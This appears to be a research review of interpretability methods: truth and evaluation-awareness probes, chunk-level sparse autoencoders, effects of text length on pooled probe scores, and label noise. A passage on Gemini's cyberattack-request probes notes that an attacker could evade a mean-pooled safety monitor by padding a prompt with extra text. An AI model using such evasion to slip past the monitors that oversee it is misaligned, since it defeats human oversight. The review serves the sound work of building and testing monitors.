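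In one test, a prompt asks for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets. The true answer is "(13)", which breaks the formatting rule, and the false one is "[11]", which follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, eight of the nine older probes had an AUC below 0.4, meaning they usually gave the false answer a higher truth score. The ninth had an AUC of 0.956 on this test but 0.000 on one where the model plays a character with a false belief. In another test, the model was given examples of wrong answers, which made false answers more likely than true ones.

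von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on data that included questions where the instructions told the model to answer incorrectly. A true answer disobeyed the instructions in these examples, so obedience no longer predicted truth. The new probe scored 1.000 on all three tests, which isn't surprising given how they had chosen its training data.

A harder test used characters such as a flat-earther and placed true and false answers after the same description of the character. The new probe scored 0.976, and the best older one 0.901. One older probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328 when the description no longer revealed the label. On another model, Gemma 4, the same probe scored almost perfectly on all three cue tests but only 0.171 with the characters, so some other cue probably remains.

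Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, studied probes that are supposed to show whether a model can tell that someone is testing it. Researchers usually train them on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, which also differ in layout. Devbunova crossed the two factors, so that tests and ordinary requests each came in both formats, and matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and ordinary chats. The model was Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as a test:

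| Prompts | Trained on benchmarks and chats | Trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test items in conversational form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary chats rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's classifications match the format almost perfectly. The probe still classified nearly all the chats as ordinary when they were rewritten in an academic tone without a benchmark layout, so the layout mattered more than the tone.

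It is less clear what the other probe learned. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes it as recovering a genuine signal of context, but both kinds of ordinary prompt came from ShareGPT, and the test items came from other collections. The probe could have learned to recognise the topics of ShareGPT requests, which stay the same when the layout changes. It was also tested on new prompts from the four sources used in training, while the standard probe was tested on two kinds of prompt that were not in its training data. Testing both probes on test items and ordinary requests from new sources would help to show whether they detect that a prompt is a test or only where it came from.

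## Do features learned from longer spans of text represent different concepts?

Because a standard SAE learns from single tokens, its latents may match document labels poorly even if the model represents what those labels describe. Researchers have therefore trained SAEs on longer spans of text. The resulting latents respond more often to topics and less often to particular words, but this depends on what the SAE has to predict as well as the length of the span.

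Some evidence suggests that token SAEs miss information that persists across tokens. *Priors in Time* (2025) points out that these SAEs treat tokens as independent, although activations are strongly correlated with the recent context. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) found that after a latent activates, the model's later activations keep pointing partly in its direction. This effect faded more slowly in natural documents than in texts spliced from sentences of different documents.

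The main designs differ in what they encode and what they learn to predict:

| SAE | What it encodes | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | one token's activation | the same activation |
| Temporal | one token's activation | the same activation, with some latents staying similar between neighbouring tokens |
| Turn-averaged, Mean-Chunk | the average activation over a conversation turn or a chunk of text | the same average |
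| Cross-Chunk | the average over a chunk | the average over a neighbouring chunk |
| Step-level | a reasoning step and the text before it | the words of the step |
| ClassifSAE | the activation at one position that summarises a text | the same activation, and the model's classification of the text |

### Why averaging changes the latents

Suppose a passage has 100 tokens, all different words. At every token, the activation contains the topic with strength 1 and the current word with strength 5. An SAE that can use only one latent per input represents only the word at each token. If we then average its latents over the passage, each word's latent is 0.05 and the topic's is 0. If we average the activations first, the topic still has strength 1 but each word has only 0.05, so the same SAE represents the topic instead.

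Averaging can also merge two concepts. Suppose the activation of every French token contains a "French" direction, the activation of every French noun also contains a "French noun" direction, and a quarter of French tokens are nouns. A token SAE receives French activations with and without the noun direction, so it can learn a separate latent for each direction. In averages over long French passages, the noun direction always has about a quarter of its strength on a single noun, so one latent for the combination reconstructs the averages almost perfectly. Researchers would probably name that latent "French". Training the SAE on averages merges the two concepts, so changing the unit of labelling would not separate them.

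### Rebuilding a chunk or predicting its neighbour

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang and colleagues compared three chunk-level SAEs with two token SAEs, a standard BatchTopK SAE and a Temporal SAE. All five had the same number of latents and were trained on layer 21 activations from Qwen3.5-9B-Base, over the same billion tokens of the Pile. The researchers cut documents into pairs of neighbouring chunks of 32 to 512 tokens each. They ran the model on each chunk separately, so attention couldn't carry information from one to the other.

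Let m₁ and m₂ be the average activations of two neighbouring chunks, and let F be the SAE's output. Leaving out a term that revives inactive latents, the first two losses are

Mean-Chunk loss = ‖F(m₁) − m₁‖²

Cross-Chunk loss = ½ (‖F(m₁) − m₂‖² + ‖F(m₂) − m₁‖²)

The third design, Joint-Chunk, uses all its latents to rebuild the chunk's own average and half of them to also predict the neighbouring chunk's average. In the main version, this prediction counts for a fifth of the loss.

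Cross-Chunk discourages latents for wording because the exact words of one chunk are little help in predicting the next. Suppose the topic and the use of a certain phrase vary equally across chunks, but the correlation between neighbouring chunks is 0.9 for the topic and 0.1 for the phrase. The best linear prediction explains a share of the variance equal to the squared correlation, which is 81 percent for the topic and 1 percent for the phrase. The SAE therefore gains little by using one of its roughly 128 active latents per chunk for the phrase, whereas Mean-Chunk would gain equally from both. But Cross-Chunk can use anything that neighbouring chunks share, including layout, an author's style or a recurring name, so its latents needn't represent meaning.

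### What the chunk-level SAEs found

Wang and colleagues tested 1,000 random latents from each SAE to see how many were high-level. They showed a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, ten texts that strongly activated each latent. A latent counted as high-level if at least six of its texts shared a topic or function and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, was enough to explain the pattern. By this test, 34.8 percent of latents were high-level for Mean-Chunk, 17.2 percent for BatchTopK and 16.8 percent for the Temporal SAE. Averaging roughly doubled the share, but about two thirds of Mean-Chunk's latents were still not high-level.

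In a retrieval test, each SAE was given a chunk and had to find another from the same document among 749 candidates of equal length. The two chunks shared at most 10 percent of their distinct words. Cross-Chunk ranked the right one in its top five 77.0 percent of the time, compared with 64.1 percent for the Temporal SAE, the better of the token SAEs. The test is close to Cross-Chunk's training objective, since information that helps predict a neighbouring chunk should also help recognise it. The result shows that Cross-Chunk's ability to match chunks extends to new documents, but it is weaker evidence that individual latents represent concepts.

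Another test used scientific texts from eight fields. For each text, the researchers found the ten with the most similar latents, and checked how many came from the same field. They also classified later papers by the majority field among their ten nearest earlier texts:

| SAE | Neighbours from the same field | Later papers classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| Temporal | 67.8% | 74.4% |
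| Mean-Chunk | 66.6% | 73.6% |
| Cross-Chunk | 70.6% | 77.4% |

Mean-Chunk grouped texts by field no better than the token SAEs did, so averaging alone wasn't enough. The grouping improved only when the SAE also had to predict the neighbouring chunk.

The last test covered five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote 500 passages for each kind. For each SAE and each kind, Wang and colleagues used 400 passages to choose one latent and kept the other 100 for testing. They set the latent's threshold so that at most 5 percent of ordinary documents exceeded it. DeepSeek also rewrote each test passage twice, once to remove the cue words but keep the reasoning, and once to do the reverse.

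On the unaltered passages, the Temporal SAE detected the most reasoning. Without the cue words, Mean-Chunk did best on backtracking (66 percent, against under 5 percent for both token SAEs). A researcher who tested only the unaltered passages would have preferred the Temporal SAE without knowing how much its latents depended on the wording.

Wang and colleagues combine the two rewritten sets into one score, the average of the share of cue-free passages detected and the share of cue-only passages rejected. A latent that is always active or never active scores 50 percent. BatchTopK scored 46.6 percent and the Temporal SAE 25.9 percent, so the Temporal latents detected 48 percentage points more of the cue-only passages than of the cue-free ones. Three versions of Joint-Chunk scored between 59.2 and 64.0 percent. They detected more of the cue-free passages, which contain real reasoning, but only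 by 18 to 28 points.

### How fair is the comparison?

The reasoning test was designed around the weaknesses of the token SAEs. Its cue-only passages had to include words that had activated the token SAEs' latents, and its cue-free passages had to avoid those words. No passages targeted surface patterns that might activate the chunk latents. Wang and colleagues argue that the test reflects a real need to find reasoning that lacks obvious cues. That justifies the cue-free passages, but a fair test of whether chunk latents depend on surface patterns would also need counterexamples written for them, like those Ma and colleagues used for token latents.

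For retrieval and classification, the token SAEs also encoded each token and then averaged the latents, while the chunk SAEs averaged the activations and then encoded the result. In the 100-token example, this difference in order alone determined whether the topic was preserved. The limits on active latents also differed: on a 200-token chunk, a token SAE has about 25,600 active values before averaging (128 per token), while a chunk SAE has about 128 in total.

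Giving averaged activations to a token SAE as a control puts that SAE at a disadvantage. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, found that a token SAE reconstructed averages with more than three times the error of an SAE trained on them, because averages differ from the single activations the token SAE was trained on.

In Wang and colleagues' reasoning test, BatchTopK's results depended heavily on the pooling method. The researchers originally scored a document by a latent's highest activation on any token, or on any chunk for the chunk SAEs. They then pooled the token latents over 128-token chunks before taking the maximum, and reset the thresholds. BatchTopK's detection rate for the original backtracking passages fell by 31 percentage points, and its rejection rate for the cue-only passages rose by 24. The Temporal SAE's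 results changed by at most five points. The researchers kept the latents they had chosen under the original scoring, so other latents might have done better under the new scoring.

The way the language model judged the latents may also have favoured the chunk SAEs. Its instructions for writing descriptions were to summarise whole 128-token texts, not to look for a word that triggered the latent. It would probably describe a token latent for "hereby" as "legal text", which could also happen under detection scoring. For the separate count of high-level latents, the instructions allowed for surface rules but didn't identify the active token, so the model could overlook a narrow but meaningful pattern, such as one sense of an ambiguous word. The count also measures what kind of concept a latent responds to, so even a latent that responds perfectly to full stops would not count as high-level.

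All of these evaluations used chunks or documents. None tested whether a chunk SAE could detect a part of speech or find the one French word in an English sentence. The study therefore shows what longer training units add, but provides little evidence about what they remove.

### What averaging loses

Der and colleagues measured part of that loss. They trained an SAE to rebuild the average activation over each turn of a conversation, using Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and a million real chats. They compared it with a token SAE and with a nested SAE, in which half the latents learn to rebuild turn averages and the full set learns to rebuild single tokens. The error in this table is relative to the size of the activation, so an SAE that always outputs zero would score 1:

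| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |

The turn-averaged SAE did worse on single tokens than using no SAE. The nested SAE came close to the specialist SAEs on both tokens and turns, so one dictionary can reconstruct both reasonably well.

The descriptions of the latents showed a similar trade-off between recognising a text from its distinctive words and summarising its broad properties. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the descriptions of the latents active on a turn and tried to pick that turn out of ten. It was right 95.0 percent of the time with token latents pooled by their maximum, and 73.9 percent of the time with turn-averaged latents. But when it judged which of two lists of descriptions more completely covered a turn's topic, style, purpose and other general properties,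 it chose the turn-averaged list in 87.9 percent of comparisons.

The second result depends on the judging procedure. In a separate check, the turn-averaged list won 83.1 percent of comparisons under the normal procedure, but only 49.1 percent when the researchers supplied the beginning of Claude's answer. A measure of similarity between descriptions and summaries also favoured the turn-averaged latents, but only by 0.663 to 0.647 for token latents summed across the turn. The descriptions were also based on different evidence, since the model writing them read whole turns for one SAE and text with marked tokens for the other.

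Some latents may also detect something simpler than their high-level descriptions suggest. One turn gave the wrong answer, 95, to a puzzle asking for the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 (the answer is 88). A turn-averaged latent active on this turn was described as "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", while the token latents seemed to respond only to numbers and digits. But the turn-averaged latent's examples were all wrong answers to nearly the same puzzle, so it may just detect the puzzle. Testing it on correct answers to the same puzzles would show whether it responds to the mistake.

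### Token SAEs that keep track of context

A Temporal SAE still encodes single tokens. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) sets aside 20 percent of the latents as high-level. An extra term in the loss makes these latents' activations similar at neighbouring tokens and different from their activations in other texts. The remaining latents help reconstruct what the high-level latents miss.

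They tested this on exam questions, labelling each token with the subject of its question. Probes on the Temporal SAE's latents identified the subject and the specific question a token came from better than probes on two standard kinds of SAE, and identified parts of speech about as well. The result for subjects is more informative than the result for questions, because recognising the question is close to the training task, as retrieval was for Cross-Chunk.

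A longer range still involves a trade-off. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random earlier one instead of its immediate neighbour, accuracy rose by 0.11 for identifying the question but fell by 0.10 for parts of speech and by 0.02 for the text's subject. The longer range therefore made the latents better at identifying a particular text but not its subject.

Luo and colleagues let the SAE learn how long each latent should last. The value it uses to rebuild the activation at token t is

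sₜ = λsₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)aₜ

where aₜ is the latent's new activation and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the SAE learns for each latent. With λ = 0.9, 35 percent of an activation's contribution remains after ten tokens. With λ = 0.5, only 0.1 percent remains.

Most latents were short-lived, but a probe restricted to the longest-lasting ones predicted the subject of a passage nearly as well as a probe on latents chosen using the subject labels. Descriptions of the slowest 1 percent of latents had lower simulation scores than descriptions of the fastest half (0.84 against 0.93 on Pythia-160M, and 0.79 against 0.89 on Gemma 2 2B). The test used only the latents' new activations at single tokens and left out what they had accumulated, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that the slow latents are less meaningful.

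Slower latents also tended to activate on punctuation and conjunctions, and faster ones on nouns. With token labels, a slow latent could therefore look like a punctuation detector even if its accumulated value followed the topic.

Luo and colleagues also retrained the Temporal SAE and found no clear difference in persistence between its high-level latents and the rest. On Pythia, the high-level latents changed more from token to token, the opposite of what Bhalla and colleagues reported. The loss may therefore not reliably separate lasting concepts from short-lived ones.

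### Longer units with other targets

Using a longer unit doesn't make an SAE favour meaning over wording if it has to reproduce the words. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains an SAE on the steps of worked solutions. The encoder reads a step and everything before it, and produces one sparse vector. The decoder has to write out the step from that vector and the earlier text, so the vector only needs to contain what the step adds.

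Yang and colleagues trained probes on these vectors and on the latents of a token SAE, which they combined across each step with a small transformer. GSM8K and MATH-500 are collections of mathematics problems:

| What the probe predicts | Token SAE | Step-level SAE (Qwen) | Step-level SAE (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a GSM8K step is correct | 74.4% | 78.6% | 80.6% |
| Whether a MATH-500 step is correct | 86.9% | 82.7% | 86.2% |
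| Whether a MATH-500 step follows from earlier ones | 67.4% | 76.6% | 71.9% |
| Length of a GSM8K step (error in tokens) | 25.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

By far the largest improvement was in predicting a step's length, which the decoder needs to reproduce the text. The step-level SAEs were also much better at predicting the first token. At predicting correctness, they did better on one collection and worse on the other. The encoder starts as a copy of a small language model, but training changes it, so its latents don't directly show what the original model represents.

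In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) changed the training objective but kept the unit the same. Their ClassifSAE and a standard SAE both encode one activation per text, taken just before the model gives its label or at the CLS token. ClassifSAE's training adds a small classifier that must predict the model's label from some of the latents, and a penalty that discourages latents from being active on more than 10 percent of texts.

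The researchers compared ClassifSAE with a standard SAE on seven models and four datasets, including news topics and film reviews. For all seven models, texts that activated the same ClassifSAE latent were more alike, as measured with a separate language model, than texts that shared a standard latent. For six of the models, removing a ClassifSAE latent also changed the model's label more often than removing a standard one. When the researchers tested ClassifSAE's two additions separately, the classifier mainly increased the latents' effect on the label, and the penalty made texts that shared a latent more alike.

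Since both SAEs encoded the same activations, the length of the text can't explain these differences. The latents matched the classes partly because ClassifSAE learned from the model's own labels. That makes them useful for explaining a classifier's decisions, but weaker evidence that an SAE trained without labels would find the same concepts.

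## How does the length of the text affect the result?

A feature can give a different result on longer texts even if it responds to each token in the same way. Length has four separate effects, and each needs its own test:

| Effect of length | Test |
|---|---|
| It changes the pooled value | Score the same passage alone and inside longer neutral text |
| It reveals the label, because texts with the concept are longer or shorter | Predict the label from length alone, then compare texts of similar length |
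| A limit on length removes the evidence but not the label | Label the shortened texts again |
| It changes which positions the activations come from | Leave out the first token, and move the same passage to other positions |

### Maxima rise and means shrink

Suppose a feature activates by mistake on 0.1 percent of tokens, independently of one another. The chance of at least one false alarm in a text grows with length, as described earlier for the maximum. The mean has the opposite problem, because one strong activation counts for less as the text grows:

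| Tokens in the text | Chance that the maximum gives a false alarm | Mean if one token activates at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6% | 0.156 |
| 128 | 12% | 0.078 |
| 1,024 | 64% | 0.010 |

Setting a separate threshold for each text length can often correct for the effect of length on the maximum score, but it helps less with the mean. In the earlier example, the probe's scores include independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and one strong token scores 10. The highest noise value is typically about 2.3 in 64 tokens and 3.2 in 1,024, so the strong token stands out at both lengths if the threshold is slightly higher for the longer text. But that token raises the mean by 1.25 times the mean's standard deviation at 64 tokens and by only 0.31 times at 1,024, which is too little for any threshold to reliably separate texts with the token from texts without it.

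Averaging over irrelevant tokens hurts performance on real data too. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compares pooling methods for compliance probes in 20 domains. The average AUC was 0.952 with the last token, 0.932 with the mean over the response and 0.853 with the mean over all tokens, so most of the loss came from including tokens outside the response. Truncation can't explain this loss, because no text had more than 512 tokens.

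In one common design, averaging does nothing except divide by the length. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained probes to judge whether claims are true. They ran a model on each claim twice, once ending in "Yes" and once in "No", and gave the probe the difference between the activations. The two versions are identical until the final token, and attention only looks backwards, so the activations at all earlier tokens cancel out:

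difference between the means = difference at the last token / n

Suppose that, along the probe's direction, the last-token difference is 6 for true claims and 2 for false ones. Averaging over a 20-token prompt reduces these differences to 0.3 and 0.1, so a threshold of 0.2 separates true claims from false ones. Averaging over a 200-token prompt reduces them to 0.03 and 0.01, so the same probe classifies every claim as false.

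The median prompt in Gorbett and colleagues' datasets ranged from under 20 tokens for short factual statements to about 195 for film reviews. When they switched from the mean over tokens to the last token, the probes for two models both accepted the same false claim less often (9.1 percent of false claims instead of 11.0 with one type of probe, and 8.8 instead of 12.2 with another). They report that the improvement follows claim length, but this is only partly convincing. With the first type of probe, nearly all of the average improvement came from one dataset, RTE, whose median claim has 58 tokens, although two other datasets have much longer claims.

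### Probes trained on short prompts and used on long ones

Google DeepMind ran into both problems when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained most of their probes without any long prompts and chose the thresholds on short ones. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens. To make long prompts, they combined short requests with code from public repositories, and the ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

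| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Sum of 20 maxima | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

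The mean probe missed almost every long attack because a 1,000-token request makes up only about 0.1 percent of a 900,000-token prompt and hardly changes the average. The third probe, which finds the highest-scoring token under each of 20 sets of weights and adds up the scores, found every long attack but also flagged most of the harmless long prompts. Chance alone could produce this many false alarms. If mistakes were independent, making a prompt 153 times as long would raise the false-alarm rate from 1.1 to 82 percent.

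The fourth probe takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest. Text elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute these averages, and one stray token is less likely to cause a false alarm. Training an attention-weighted probe on long prompts worked about as well, but it multiplied the resources needed for training by 22.

These results don't isolate length, because the long prompts also contained far more code, and the code's subject matter may have caused some of the false alarms. Adding different kinds of neutral text to the same requests would separate the two explanations, and testing at 10,000 and 100,000 tokens would show at what length each probe starts to fail.

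The results also show why researchers should report scores by length. If 95 percent of attacks were short and 5 percent long, the mean probe would miss only 18 percent overall, even though an attacker could avoid detection almost every time by adding enough text.

### SAEs on longer contexts

A moderate increase in length seems to do less harm, at least to how well SAEs rebuild activations. *Llama Scope* (2024) trained its SAEs on sequences of 1,024 tokens. On 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens, their reconstruction error over the last 1,024 tokens was 12 percent higher than on the training data, and the average number of active latents rose from 50 to 55. This doesn't establish that each latent still responds to the same concept, because a latent could become less reliable without much effect on the total error.

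Der and colleagues ran their turn-averaged SAE on documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, about 150 times as long as the average training example. In the examples they present, the SAE identified the documents' broad concepts more reliably than token latents summed over the whole document. But a few examples can't show how often this happens, and summing favours token latents that activate weakly throughout a long text.

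### When length gives away the label

A probe can separate two classes by length alone if the texts in one class are longer, because activations contain information about position. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, used linear regression to predict the logarithm of a token's position from its activation. The regression explained 92 to 99 percent of the variance in eight models. The last token's position is the length of the text, so a last-token probe can easily use length to separate the classes.

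Activations also contain information about text that the model hasn't written yet. *How Much is Left?* (2026) describes a linear probe that predicts the length of the answer from activations at the end of the prompt. For Qwen3-32B on a set of mathematics problems, its error was 29 percent lower than that of a constant guess. A probe that seems to predict refusal from the prompt could therefore be predicting a short answer.

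The simplest check is to measure how well length alone predicts the label. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this in an audit of probes for unsafe behaviour. In one scenario, which changed the persona in a conversation, the probes beat a method based on the model's responses in 11 of 12 comparisons. But response length alone had an AUC of 0.995 for Llama and 0.64 to 0.71 for the other three model families. Only the Mistral probe did better than length, by 2.5 percentage points.

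Other cues can predict a label even when text length predicts it poorly. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), length alone had an AUC of 0.799 on a refusal dataset and 0.595 on an evaluation-awareness dataset. A classifier based on how often each word appeared scored 0.993 on both.

A probe can also beat the length baseline by combining length with another cue, so it helps to compare texts of similar length. Suppose 80 percent of texts with a concept are long, 80 percent of the others are short, and a feature responds only to long texts. Its AUC is 0.80 overall but 0.50 within each length group.

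*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (2026) reports a drop of this kind for a method that detects unusual inputs. After length matching, its AUC fell from 0.836 to 0.455 on jailbreaks and from 0.919 to 0.530 on spam, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Matching texts by length can discard most of the data. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compares mathematics problems with factual questions, and pairing them by nearly identical length left only 20 usable examples. The two groups still looked separate in a plot, but 20 examples were too few for a proper test, so the researchers matched texts within broader ranges of length instead. In one analysis in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, matching kept only 30 percent of the spam inputs. After matching, the result applies only to the lengths that both classes share.

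*Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes a way to keep more of the data. The method sorts the texts by length into groups of equal size, with at least 25 pairs of positive and negative examples in each group. It then removes any remaining linear relation between score and length, calculates the AUC in each group and combines the results. The method still works poorly when the classes barely overlap in length, as in one of the paper's three benchmarks.

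Sometimes length is part of the concept. Detailed explanations are longer than brief ones, for example, so a probe for detail should score lower after matching for length even if it works properly. Testing on another dataset can help, because length may relate to the label differently there. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares four signals of whether a model's answer is correct and finds that length carries over least well to other datasets.

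### What a limit on length can remove

Researchers often cut texts to a fixed number of tokens to save computation. This also makes lengths more equal, so length is less useful for predicting the label. But the label usually describes the whole text, and the cut may remove the part that justified it.

| Study | Limit in tokens | Activation used | What the limit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 64 | maximum | a change of plan late in a solution |
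| Delisle and Tan | 64 | mean | the verdict at the end of a long review |
| Karvonen and colleagues | 128 | mean | a rebuttal late in an essay |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 1,024 | last token | a heading or instruction at the start of a long document |

The last row differs because Kantamneni and colleagues remove tokens from the beginning of long texts and keep the end.

Suppose each positive text has 1,000 tokens and contains a single rebuttal at a random position. If the texts are cut to their first 128 tokens, only about 13 percent still contain the rebuttal. If the labels stay the same, even a perfect detector of rebuttals misses the other 87 percent, and its AUC is only 0.56. With five rebuttals at independent positions, about half of the texts keep at least one. A concept that runs through the whole text, such as being written in German, is still present however short the cut text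 is.

Most concepts in SAEBench are like this, so 128 tokens is a reasonable limit there. The choice of extract still matters, though, especially for computer code. SAEBench drops the first 150 characters of each code file, or about 50 tokens, because many files open with a licence that could otherwise fill nearly 40 percent of the extract.

Raising the length limit changes the pooled value as well as how much text is included, so comparing scores at several limits isn't enough to show that truncation removed the evidence. A more direct test is to have people or a model label the shortened texts without seeing the rest. If many labels change, the low score is partly due to the dataset.

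### Early tokens and extreme activations

Early tokens have little context, and they make up a larger share of a short text than of a long one. If a feature activates on a topic only after the first 20 tokens, it is inactive on 31 percent of a 64-token text but 2 percent of a 1,024-token one. Its mean activation will be lower on the short text even if the topic is equally clear in both.

The first token can also have an extremely large activation that has little to do with the text. Delisle and Tan studied these massive activations in ten language models. In the middle layers, a single direction accounted for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the activations. They tested how much of this came from the first token by leaving it out:

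| Model | Share of variance, all tokens | Share without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Leaving out the first token therefore solves the problem in some models but not in others. Whether this works can also depend on how researchers prepare the text. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama without the marker that normally opens a text, the direction still accounted for 91 percent of the variance after they left out the first token.

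One SAE explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The latents that seemed most important to the model also changed between training runs, because each run used different latents to reconstruct the dominant direction. Removing that direction before training and adding it back afterwards made the top latents much more consistent across runs.

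Text length also affects comparisons of SAEs across context lengths. For a published SAE for Pythia 160M, the unexplained share of the variance rose from 2.4 percent with 128-token contexts to 11.9 percent with 2,049-token contexts, because longer contexts contain fewer first tokens for the same amount of text. The extreme activations, which the SAE reconstructs almost perfectly, therefore contribute less to the total. Outside the dominant direction, the unexplained share fell slightly, from 19.4 to 17.8 percent, so the overall rise does not necessarily mean that the SAE is worse on long text.

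Massive activations could also let a probe that uses the mean detect a text's length. If the first token has a value of 3,000 along some direction and the other tokens have values near zero, the mean is about 47 for a 64-token text and 3 for a 1,024-token one. The probe could then estimate the length from that direction alone.

Delisle and Tan found little sign of such a problem in their own probes, which classified topics, sentiment and emotions from averages over up to 64 tokens. Removing the dominant direction from the full activations changed average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in each of eight models. The direction alone gave 38 to 40 percent accuracy, compared with about 35 percent for random guessing. But they didn't choose these tasks to differ in length, so the result doesn't rule out the problem in datasets where one class has much longer texts.

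They also tried the final token of texts with up to 128 tokens. With 20 latents from a standard SAE, averaging over tokens was 8 to 18 percentage points more accurate than using the final token. Compliance probes did best with the final token, but they used the full activation and a different kind of text.

Researchers can test directly for an effect of position by placing the same passage after 0, 50 and 500 tokens of neutral text and comparing the activations on the passage itself. Bondielli and colleagues did a small version of this when they put "1." in front of a sentence. If the activations change only when the passage moves away from the start, the first position is the likely cause. If they keep changing as it moves further, the feature depends on position or earlier context more generally.

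## How do labelling errors differ between tokens and documents?

A good feature can get a low score because the labels are wrong. Some errors are random slips, and others are systematic, as when a labeller always overlooks sarcasm. When researchers copy a document's label to each of its tokens, the label can be right for the document but wrong for most of the tokens. These errors are a particular problem because they follow the document's topic, so a probe can learn them.

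### Random errors and rare concepts

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, derive how random errors change a measured AUC. If a is the share of wrong labels among examples labelled positive, and b is the share among those labelled negative, then

AUC′ = (1 − a − b) · AUC + (a + b) / 2

AUC′ is the chance that a random example labelled positive scores higher than a random one labelled negative. Both labels are right with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), and the first example then scores higher with probability AUC. Both are wrong with probability ab, and the first then scores higher with probability 1 − AUC. If only one label is wrong, both examples belong to the same class, so the chance is one half. Weighting these chances by the probability of each case and adding them gives the formula.

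The same rate of labelling errors can distort results far more for tokens than for documents, because most concepts are rarer among tokens. Suppose a labeller gets 2 percent of labels wrong at random. If half the documents have the concept, 2 percent of the positive labels and 2 percent of the negative labels are wrong, and a perfect detector has a measured AUC of 0.98. If the concept instead occurs on 100 of 10,000 tokens, the labeller correctly marks 98 of these but also wrongly marks 198 of the other 9,900. About 67 percent of the positive labels are then wrong, and a perfect detector has a measured AUC of only 0.67.

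If a + b is below 1, the better of two detectors still gets the higher AUC, although the gap between them shrinks. The same holds for balanced error, the average of the error rates on positives and negatives. Menon and colleagues show that, for most other measures, finding the best threshold requires some knowledge of the true class or error rates.

Researchers can also recheck a sample by hand to estimate a and b, then solve the formula for the true AUC. With a = 0.10, b = 0.05 and a measured AUC of 0.84, the true AUC is (0.84 − 0.075) / 0.85, or 0.90.

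The formula describes scoring, but wrong labels can also affect training. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, prove that training for AUC on wrong labels has the same best solution as training on correct ones if the loss is symmetric, meaning that the penalties for a score and its opposite always add to the same number. The logistic loss, which most probes use, isn't symmetric, so wrong labels may lead to a different probe even with plenty of data.

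### Copying a document's label to its tokens

Suppose every document has 100 tokens, of which five carry the concept in positive documents and none do in negative documents. If researchers copy each document's label to all its tokens, 95 percent of the positive token labels are wrong (a = 0.95) and none of the negative ones are (b = 0). Measured against these labels, a perfect token detector, active on exactly the five concept tokens in each positive document, has 100 percent precision but 5 percent recall. Its AUC is 0.05 + 0.475 = 0.525, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

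F1 is even more misleading here. When half the documents are positive, the perfect detector scores about 0.10, while a rule that flags every token scores 0.67.

The AUC formula also assumes that the wrongly labelled positives are like any other tokens without the concept. Inherited labels break this assumption. The other 95 tokens come from the same documents as the five, so they share a topic and often a style, and attention may have copied information about the concept to them. A feature that is active on every token of the positive documents, and on nothing else, would get a perfect score:

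| Where the feature is active | AUC with inherited labels | AUC with correct token labels |
|---|---|---|
| The five tokens with the concept | 0.525 | 1.00 |
| Every token of a positive document | 1.00 | 0.76 |

The inherited labels reverse the ranking. A probe trained on them could learn the topic for the same reason, and more documents wouldn't help, because the topic really is the better predictor of these labels. (Rathi and Radford's medical probes mostly avoided this shortcut.)

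As a precaution, Goldberg and colleagues leave the unmarked tokens of positive documents out of the comparison. But the topic feature in the table would then also score 1.00, so this can't replace a test on tokens from the same document.

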